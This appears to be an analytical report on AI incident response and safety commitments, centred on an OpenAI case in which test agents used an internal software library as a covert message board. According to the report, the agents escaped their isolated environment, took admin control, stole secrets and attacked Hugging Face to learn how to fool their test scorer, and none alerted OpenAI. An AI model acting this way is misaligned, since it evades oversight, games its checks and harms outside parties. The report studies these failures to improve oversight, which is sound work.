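Most of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents could fetch software from a shared library called Artifactory. They learned to leave one another notes there, creating what OpenAI calls a message board, and used flaws in the library to get online.

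| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | OpenAI doesn't say |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the message board and moving through the network | Advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Somebody had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory | Took it offline and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
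| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had suffered a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Something was using internal accounts in an unusual way, which they traced to ExploitGym | Began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert |
| 20 July | Their agents held credentials stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym completely |

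### The team that noticed in May

The message board began during training on 12 May, when an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and started leaving their own. By 26 May some had reached the internet through the library, partly by using what they had learned from the notes. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.

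OpenAI doesn't name the team, and doesn't say whom the team told or whether anyone considered pausing the training. The team may have found it hard to tell how serious the problem was, because OpenAI allowed internet access in some runs and not in others. A pause would presumably have delayed a model and left expensive computers idle, but OpenAI gives no estimate of the cost.

This may have been the most valuable chance to act. The research model that later led the attack was trained while the message board was available. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and that serious cases of unintended communication rose sharply during one of that model's training runs. If somebody had paused training in May and removed the message board, the model might have behaved differently in July. This is uncertain because agents also learned to cooperate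 from training with an official collaboration tool.

### The advice on 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. The on-call responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. They probably didn't yet know about the administrator rights, because OpenAI describes responders finding evidence of those only on 5 July.

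OpenAI says its on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". It doesn't say whom they advised, who made the final decision, or what reasons they gave. One plausible reason is that people expect hacking during a hacking test. If the responders believed the environment was sealed, the alert may have looked like a side effect of a test that was working. Stopping the run would also have meant losing its results and the computing time already used, though OpenAI gives no figures for this loss.

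These responders understood a good deal of what the agents were doing and judged that it wasn't serious enough to stop, whereas the invented engineer was unsure whether the alert was another logging fault. In a tabletop exercise, the responders could have sincerely promised to stop any run in which agents were escaping and still given the same advice on 27 June, because they may not have thought of this as an escape.

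Stopping that run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from later runs, after OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory and the agents had found a new way out. Stopping it would have helped mainly if it had led someone to ask why agents in supposedly separate tests were communicating with each other.

### A repair and a quick restart

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had gained administrator-level control. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

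Taking the library offline was probably the easiest decision staff made, because it had already crashed. Keeping the evaluations paused until somebody understood what the agents had been doing would have been harder. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart, what evidence they asked for, or whether a release depended on the evaluation results.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware at this point of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. But on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. OpenAI doesn't explain why this information didn't reach the leaders, or why those who had it didn't see how much it mattered.

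Without that information, the crash looked like an ordinary break-in through a software flaw, and fixing the flaw was a sensible response. The repair blocked the route the agents had been using, but the agents had found another way to the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the evaluations resumed.

### The attack itself

OpenAI lists no alerts between 5 and 19 July. Nobody at the company seems to have known about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so nobody there was deciding whether to let it continue. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

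The agents often recognised that attacking outside companies wasn't part of their task. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That fairly describes the period between 8 and 13 July, but it doesn't explain the earlier decisions, because monitoring tools had produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and people had investigated both.

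Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI gives no sign that anyone there suspected its own agents at that stage. In May, agents had used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team that noticed forbidden internet access that month knew about this. Anyone who knew would have had good reason to check the agents as soon as they read the announcement.

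### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The last alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, 19 July, which was 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC.

Meanwhile, agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys. They also took control of a machine outside their test environment and created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the responders began to stop the runs, an agent solved the hacking challenge OpenAI had set.

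OpenAI writes that it stopped the evaluations "shortly after investigating the initial alert". That may be true, but the five hours and 34 minutes could include several kinds of delay. Perhaps nobody read the alert until people got up. Perhaps somebody read it immediately but needed hours to find the run responsible. Or the responders may have known the cause by seven in the morning and waited for a senior person's approval. OpenAI could fix the first delay by changing the shifts, the second with better tools, and the third by giving on-call staff more authority. It doesn't publish the times that would show which delays occurred, or say who ordered the stop.

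Stopping the runs would have meant losing their results. The responders had more reason to accept that loss than they had on 27 June, because something was now misusing accounts inside OpenAI. They had no evidence of a connection with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

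The earlier alerts also came at weekends, on Saturday 27 June and on Sunday 5 July, the day after Independence Day. OpenAI doesn't say where its on-call staff were or how they divided their shifts, so some may have been working normal hours in another country. Even so, a tabletop exercise on a weekday afternoon would be a poor guide to how quickly the right people can meet at five on a Sunday morning.

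### Did they fail to recognise a new kind of event?

OpenAI's own explanation is mostly that the danger was hard to recognise. It describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and says such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security specialist might see a software flaw, while an alignment researcher (someone who studies whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend) might see agents cheating on a test. Somebody had to combine the two observations to understand the danger.

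This explanation fits early July well. The responders found a compromised library, so they repaired it. They were in a similar position to the surprised pilots, and to the officials in RAND's European exercise who debated what they were facing.

But a failure to recognise the problem can't be the whole explanation, because some staff had recognised part of it. The team in May saw forbidden internet access, and the responders on 27 June identified the message board. The company seems to have failed to pass on what these people knew, or to see what it implied. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says that analysing agents' logs sounds like "101 of agent monitoring". His company was the victim, and reading the logs of tens of thousands of agents is a large job, but his complaint is reasonable because staff already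 knew that some agents were communicating.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have helped between 8 and 11 July, when no alert reached anyone. It wouldn't by itself have changed the decision on 27 June, when people received an alert and investigated it.

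OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In its report, OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts the on-call staff handled in June, or how many were harmless. Their advice on 27 June would look careless if they had handled only two alerts, but would be much easier to understand if they had investigated fifty from hacking tests and found nothing dangerous.

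### Did they lack the authority to stop?

The evidence for unclear authority is indirect but fairly good. In its list of reforms, OpenAI promises to clarify who makes "consequential decisions" in such incidents, including pausing activity, isolating systems and approving their return to use. A company usually doesn't need to clarify this if everyone already knows. OpenAI also promises to specify which teams must take part in the response.

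That still doesn't show that uncertainty about authority affected the decision on 27 June. The strongest evidence would be someone who wanted to stop the run and couldn't get permission, and OpenAI describes no such person. The on-call staff gave their opinion, which, as far as outsiders can tell, was that the run could continue. Uncertainty about authority more plausibly explains some of the delay on 19 July, when the reasons to stop were stronger.

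Staff may also have lacked a quick way to stop evaluations. OpenAI is now building tools that will let responders halt them across the company "quickly and conclusively", which presumably they couldn't do before. The clean-up also suggests this. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models involved, but six days later OpenAI found another version still running and shut it down. In a tabletop exercise, a participant can say "we stop the run" and the facilitator will usually treat the run as stopped.

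### Did pressure to release models matter?

The accounts from staff come from a New York Times report by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, which The Straits Times carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). According to the report, two employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they were worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw the messages, so this is better evidence than a later memory of a conversation.

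Few of the Dutch students reported an unethical experimenter, but these two employees raised their concerns inside the company. Their case doesn't contradict the experiment, because nobody knows how many of their colleagues had the same worry and said nothing. It shows that a company can fail to act even when its staff speak up, so an exercise that tests only whether employees would report a problem would miss how executives respond.

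*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) gives a longer account of the Times report, in Chinese. The two employees said the company added no safety measures after they warned it. Other staff said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster.

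The emails are good evidence that release dates affected how carefully OpenAI monitored its tests. They are much weaker evidence about the on-call staff, who may never have heard of them. The research model that led the attack wasn't meant for release, so there was no launch of that model to delay. But the same evaluations included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, and a deadline can influence people even when nobody mentions it.

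In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, California's attorney general blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The attorney general also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. That phrase doesn't specify whether staff saw the signs and ignored them or never noticed them, a difference that matters a great deal for predicting how overseers behave.

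No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (CNBC, quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the messages that staff sent on 27 June and 19 July come out in the case, outsiders may learn why staff acted as they did.

The present evidence suggests different explanations for different decisions. Failure to recognise the event best explains the quick repair and restart in early July. Pressure to release models helps explain why monitoring was limited, and may have contributed to the restart. Unclear authority or slow tools could explain part of the delay on 19 July. The advice on 27 June is the hardest to explain, because the people who gave it had the most relevant facts and OpenAI hasn't published their reasons.

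### Is there any sign of fear or stress?

OpenAI's report contains no evidence that anyone was afraid, exhausted or under acute stress when they made these decisions. That doesn't show they were calm, because companies rarely describe their employees' feelings in technical reports, especially when lawyers are involved. The people who answered an alert at dawn on a Sunday may well have been tired.

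The advice on 27 June reads more like a routine judgement by people who thought the situation was under control. Nothing in the incident suggests that OpenAI's staff failed because strong feelings overwhelmed them. If that reading is right, an exercise with added fear wouldn't have predicted the failure, but one that hid the important alert among ordinary ones might have.

Conditions were probably different after 20 July, when OpenAI knew what its agents had done and teams across the company were reporting to its executives. OpenAI made some decisions, including the one to stop work on the research model, during this more public and higher-stakes period.

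### Incidents at other companies

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed incidents in which advanced models escaped test environments and attacked other computer systems without the company's knowledge, according to 杨's account of the Times report. OpenAI had the most incidents, and experts considered some of them the most troubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, blamed poor security and careless training at OpenAI but said that other AI companies weren't much better.

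The other incidents make it less likely that a single bad decision on one shift explains everything, but they don't show whether OpenAI's staff were unusually slow. Judging that would require each company to publish when its first alert came, when someone understood it and when the run stopped. Anthropic's ten-day investigation of the 2025 espionage campaign is a poor comparison because its staff were tracing people who misused a public model, while OpenAI's responders could have halted their own test.

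By 16 July, three days after the main activity ended, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, begun replacing stolen credentials and told the public. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until 20 July. Hugging Face had an advantage because the victim of an intrusion can see the damage directly. But OpenAI had been hosting the agents' message board, and its staff had known about an earlier version of the board since at least June.

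### Had anybody rehearsed the response?

In August, OpenAI referred to its "existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan" and promised to add a procedure for misaligned agents, which act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI didn't say whether anyone consulted the plan on 27 June, 5 July or 19 July, or mention any rehearsal of it before the incident. By then OpenAI had dropped its recommendation of yearly safety drills. Its spokesperson later mentioned preparedness exercises but gave no dates.

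Without a public record, outsiders can't conclude that OpenAI never practised the plan, or that practice would have sped up the response. They also can't use the incident to argue that exercises fail, because they don't know whether the people on call had taken part in one. A rehearsal might well have revealed any doubt about who could stop an evaluation. But if it had begun with a clear announcement that agents had escaped, which is equally possible, staff would not have practised the judgement that went wrong on 27 June.

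If the on-call responders had written in a May exercise that they would stop any run in which agents communicated without permission, the exercise would have failed to predict their advice in June. But if they had written that such communication was normal in a hacking test, the exercise would have predicted their advice and given the company a month to correct them.

OpenAI has since set a more definite rule. The most severe alerts from the system that monitors agents' reasoning now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

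If the rule had covered the 19 July alert and staff had obeyed it, they would have paused the runs by about 13:03 UTC, even if the page had taken half an hour to arrive and the responders had used all their allotted time. That was an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

It is less certain that the rule would have worked on 27 June. Taken literally, it would have required a pause, because the alert was real. But staff who expect hacking tests to set off security alarms might have called the alert a false positive, which would have let the run continue. OpenAI could reduce this risk by stating that unauthorised communication between agents always counts as a real alert, whatever the test is for. OpenAI says it is developing severity-based triggers for such behaviour, but it doesn't say in its August report whether anyone has practised using them.

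## Do AI companies and regulators keep commitments that become costly?

AI companies have kept some of the safety commitments they made in calm conditions, but they have weakened or removed several that could have stopped them from training or releasing models. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work when no published rule clearly required it. Predictions based on the companies' written policies would therefore have overestimated their caution in some cases and underestimated it in others.

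A company can change a promise before it falls due, an option that an engineer who has promised to stop a suspicious run doesn't have. Counting only broken promises therefore overstates how well company commitments predict what companies do.

### Who decides that a commitment applies?

Most of these commitments are conditional: the company names a trigger, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and an action, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release. Suppose the engineer's employer promises to pause training if its agents escape from a standard test environment more than half the time. Somebody has to choose the test, decide whether 48% is close enough to count, and tell the team training the next model to stop. The chief executive may be able to grant an exception, and the board could raise the limit to 70% before the next test.

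Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, staff experts write a risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or release should follow. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

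The two executives who decide whether a trigger has been met can also propose changing it, and at least one of them is accountable for the company's revenue. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The officer also makes the judgement calls about what the policy means.

Anthropic has some checks on its commitments. At least 200 employees see its unredacted risk reports, staff can report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer assesses whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

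### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures can't keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic has revised it eight times since. The table lists the revisions that most weakened the requirements that could delay a model.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
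|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help leads to more tests, and no longer automatically to stricter safeguards | At the levels first considered, the ability didn't need stricter safeguards |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for the next safety level before it builds models at the current one | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
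| May 2025 | The security standard then coming into use no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The threats at that level don't justify it |
| February 2026 | Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors | If one company pauses alone, the world may become less safe |
| July 2026 | The threshold for AI-accelerated research isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, however much AI contributes | In that case progress may not speed up further |

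Anthropic kept an important commitment in May 2025. It activated the stricter safeguards even though it couldn't be sure that its models had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It has since described the cost to the company as reasonable. Also in May 2025, it narrowed the security standard, which made the commitment somewhat easier to keep.

A company can also break a promise without knowing it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of the classifiers it uses to block dangerous requests had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap doesn't seem to have resulted from a decision to save money or please customers. An outsider checking during those months whether Anthropic was keeping its promises would have concluded that it was keeping this one.

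The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first was that its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. The second was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety. The third was that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. A RAND report had called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

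Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay a model that can greatly accelerate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and its own are worse. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether it is in either situation. Neither commitment applies in a close race with careless rivals, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Since April 2026 the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other situations, and the current version says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

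Some of the people who relied on the old promise seem to have misread it. In a post about the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the employee accepts that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was Anthropic's fault. A critic replied in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them in this way.

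That account is one critic's memory of private conversations. If it's accurate, the employees may well have been sincere. They were predicting what their colleagues and bosses would do under pressure, and the students in Van Boven and colleagues' experiments overestimated other people's courage even more than their own.

### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches it if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

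"Double" means two years' normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so achieving that in one year would count as doubling. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects this pace.

The definition is precise, but people with access to the same data still disagreed about whether Anthropic had met it. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report called it "plausible" that the overall factor was above two. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July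 had plausibly crossed the threshold already, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted evidence, thought in early November that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

The difference between 1.97 and 2 can hardly matter for safety, but it can decide whether a commitment applies. People making such a close call will find reasonable arguments on both sides, so commercial interests can easily influence their decision.

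On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing, so securities law may have done more than the safety policy to get the statement published when it was.

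Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The policy lists work for the company to do:

- ambitious research on security
- central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats from staff and from AI systems
- systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended
- internal attacks on its safeguards that find more weaknesses than its public bounty programmes do
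- reports on all this, with at least one outside reviewer

Anthropic completed an automated system for attacking its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months before the deadline, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It had only "moderate confidence" of reaching this goal when it set it. This counts in the company's favour, although building a research tool costs much less than halting a product.

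Several of the stricter duties apply only to models the policy calls "highly capable," meaning those that cross the threshold. But Anthropic had just said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to cross it. The company met the threshold through a trend across models, some not yet built. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify these models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects. Outsiders therefore can't tell when the stricter duties begin.

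On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) had taken the company's share filing to mean that it wouldn't slow down on its own. That was a reasonable reading, but it turned out to be too pessimistic about what the company would do.

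It's hard to say how much the threshold had to do with the pause. Amodei had been calling for the whole industry to slow down since September. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The pause also doesn't deal directly with the danger behind the threshold, since a company can withhold a model from customers while using it to build the next one. Anthropic had planned to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, but met the threshold two months before then.

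### OpenAI's two-week pause

In its original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI said it wouldn't release a model whose risk was above "medium" after safeguards, and wouldn't develop one further if that risk was above "high".

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its earlier rules with ones that let it release a "high risk" model if it had taken suitable steps to reduce the danger. It would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025). Any such change came with conditions, such as admitting it publicly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that as models improve, safety will depend more on "having the right real-world safeguards in place".

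There is a good argument for this, since models were bound to exceed a "medium" rating and a company that could never release a better model would soon abandon the rule. The exception for rivals is harder to defend, because it ties OpenAI's standards partly to those of its least careful competitor.

The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 soon tested the framework. Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards models for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many other jobs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

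In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to having safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks of development once a model in development reaches the "Critical" level. The company must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that a coming model, Astra, might have reached that level for cyberattacks. This was a strong reason to hold back work on Astra until the safeguards were ready. But it isn't clear that the rule on halting required the pause, because OpenAI hadn't decided that Astra was definitely Critical.

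OpenAI gives both Astra and the July incident as reasons for acting, and doesn't say that the framework required it to stop. It also doesn't publish the dates of the two-week pause, so outsiders can't tell whether it began before or after the decision about Astra. Most likely, the framework called for part of what OpenAI did, and a public embarrassment made the company go further. OpenAI had released Astra by November, so the pause delayed its plans without cancelling them.

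This is limited evidence that companies become more cautious after something goes wrong. We can infer little from it about whether they would pause for a warning sign alone. OpenAI's staff had let the run continue in June, when there was a warning but no public harm.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, most of which date from 2023. The new version could be stricter, since the incident exposed dangers in testing that the company had underestimated. But the timing invites suspicion, because OpenAI is changing the rules just as they begin to apply.

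### Abandoned under pressure, or corrected?

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments in February 2026, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. A promise to pause is most useful when competitors won't pause. A company that drops the promise for that reason is like an engineer who promises to stop any suspicious run unless stopping it would annoy the other team.

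Anthropic's defenders can reply that it wrote the policy when its models were little more than chatbots, and that it has since learned that the tests are inconclusive and that no company can build some of the safeguards alone. They can also argue that it would be foolish to keep a rule that puts the least careful developer in the lead just to look consistent.

The reply works better for some of Anthropic's reasons than for others. The company could hardly have known in 2023 how ambiguous its biology tests would be, or how little the US government would do. But it already had strong rivals, and it must have known that it would lose ground to them if it paused. On this point, it seems to have learned mainly how much it minded losing ground, rather than anything new about the world. A board can reach that conclusion calmly over several months, without fear or any other strong feeling.

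To distinguish a correction from a retreat, outsiders could check whether the company said beforehand what would justify a change. Anthropic's earlier warning about other developers counts in its favor, even if its staff gave a different impression. Outsiders could also check how close the company was to the trigger when it changed the policy. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than nine months before it announced that it had met the research threshold, so its internal forecasts from February could show whether it expected to meet the threshold soon. Minutes and emails could show whether the safety staff asked for the change or objected to it.

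The direction of the changes also matters. If new information were as likely to call for tighter rules as for looser ones, a company that revised its policy ten times would have only about a 1% chance of loosening it in nine or more of those revisions. Anthropic's eight revisions are more mixed, because some added thresholds, public reports or outside review. But counting the changes gives each one equal weight, and the February change weakened the promise to pause more than the additions strengthened it.

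If Anthropic dropped its promise because rivals wouldn't match it, it should restore the promise once the main rivals agree to pause under the same conditions. That would be the best test, and if Anthropic still refused, the critics would have the better explanation.

### What regulators did after July

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and keep those models secure. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, a research model that the company used only internally carried out most of the attack.

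The law may still cover part of the incident, because the tests also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. A regulator making that argument would have to show what Sol contributed. The European Commission's power to fine developers under these rules was also not due to begin until 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. The duty could easily fail to cover a dangerous model during testing, before anyone has bought access to it, even though its wording looks clear.

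California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. OpenAI announced its role in the attack the day after it traced the stolen credentials to its agents. A public announcement isn't a formal report, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have hidden the incident once it understood it. The long delay came earlier, while staff didn't recognise what they were seeing, and a reporting deadline doesn't shorten that kind of delay.

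American states responded with their general legal powers. Within weeks, 15 of them told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and by late August Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena. California's attorney general sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, and is seeking civil penalties and a court order. Meanwhile, the federal government has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

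In RAND's European exercise, officials playing ministers struggled over whether to act against a developer their government had funded. The states' response doesn't contradict that result, because state attorneys general hadn't put public money into OpenAI. Most of them are also elected, so suing an unpopular company may help them. A better comparison would be a national government that has invested heavily in its own AI company, but the July incident didn't force such a government to decide whether to act.

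The attorneys general had not promised in advance to do any of this either. Laws of this kind specify what a company must report, but usually let officials choose whether to investigate or sue. Someone trying to predict what a regulator will do would learn more from how often and how quickly it has used its powers than from the wording of the law. Four months is fast for a lawsuit of this size, but a series of AI agent escapes can do its damage in hours.

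California's case could also change how companies write their commitments. If the court treats OpenAI's alleged breaches of its own policies as evidence against the company, breaking a policy will become legally riskier. That would give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make them vaguer.

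## Which exercises come closest to real conduct, and how can that be tested?

For an engineer on the night shift, the exercise closest to a real incident would probably be an unannounced drill that arrives through the usual pager, among ordinary alerts. It would include much that a tabletop exercise leaves out, such as dealing with false alarms, working at a keyboard and having to decide alone. No AI company seems to have published a comparison of how the same staff acted in such drills and in real incidents, so the case for these drills comes from other fields. A company could make the comparison itself at modest cost.

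The designs in the table address different reasons why people don't do what they said they would.

| Design | Part of the gap it might close | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced drills | In a meeting, everyone already knows something is wrong | Lost sleep, and real alerts that staff mistake for drills |
| Training with gradually rising stress | People aren't used to working under pressure | Distress and trainers' time |
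| Varied scenarios | People practise a response but not recognising when to use it | Slower, clumsier practice sessions |
| Breaking live systems | Tools and phone lines fail in ways nobody thinks to mention | Real disruption |
| If-then plans | People mean to act but miss the moment | Little help if the "if" is vague |
| Authority delegated in advance | People wait for permission | More unnecessary stops |
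| Automatic halts | Nobody answers, or nobody decides | More unnecessary stops |

### Drills nobody expects

From December 2015 to May 2016, actors went to the emergency departments of 49 New York hospitals and faked symptoms of measles or MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease. Mary Foote and colleagues reported in 2017 that staff masked and isolated the patient in 78% of the 95 drills, typically eight and a half minutes after arrival, but cleaned their hands in only 36%.

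A tabletop exercise would probably not have produced that last figure, because any nurse would say they clean their hands. The drills also measured delay, which people in a discussion can only guess at. But Foote and colleagues had no record of what the same staff had said they would do, so the drills show how people behaved but not how well anyone could have predicted it.

Realistic exercises can be expensive when they need crowds and vehicles. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Emergency services in London test response to a terrorist attack* describes a live exercise that involved more than 200 people over two days. According to The Independent's *London's Canary Wharf hosts largest ever terror attack training exercise* (2026), another exercise in June 2026 involved up to 1,000 emergency and security staff, plus dozens of actors.

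The engineer's drill would need far fewer people. Engineers already do their real work on a screen, so a harmless program that imitates the agents' traffic could set off the same alert. Surprising a minister with a convincing national crisis is much harder, and the organisers should tell the armed forces beforehand.

Unannounced drills can also lead people to mistake a real incident for a drill. On the morning of 11 September 2001, a US air defence centre was in the middle of a large exercise when civilian air traffic controllers reported a hijacking. The person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The official commission found that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because extra staff were on duty. An engineer working alone at night would not have that help, and might decide that a real alert was probably this month's drill.

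Drills can also upset people. Mai ElSherief and colleagues (2021) compared social media posts from 114 American school communities in the 90 days before and after active-shooter drills. Signs of stress and anxiety rose by 42%, and signs of depression by 39%. The researchers worked with Everytown, a gun-control campaign group, and inferred feelings from the posts. A suspicious-traffic alert is much less frightening than an active-shooter drill. Still, an AI company should ask staff in advance to agree to a year of drills, keep only the dates secret, and give people time off after a bad night.

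### Adding stress by degrees

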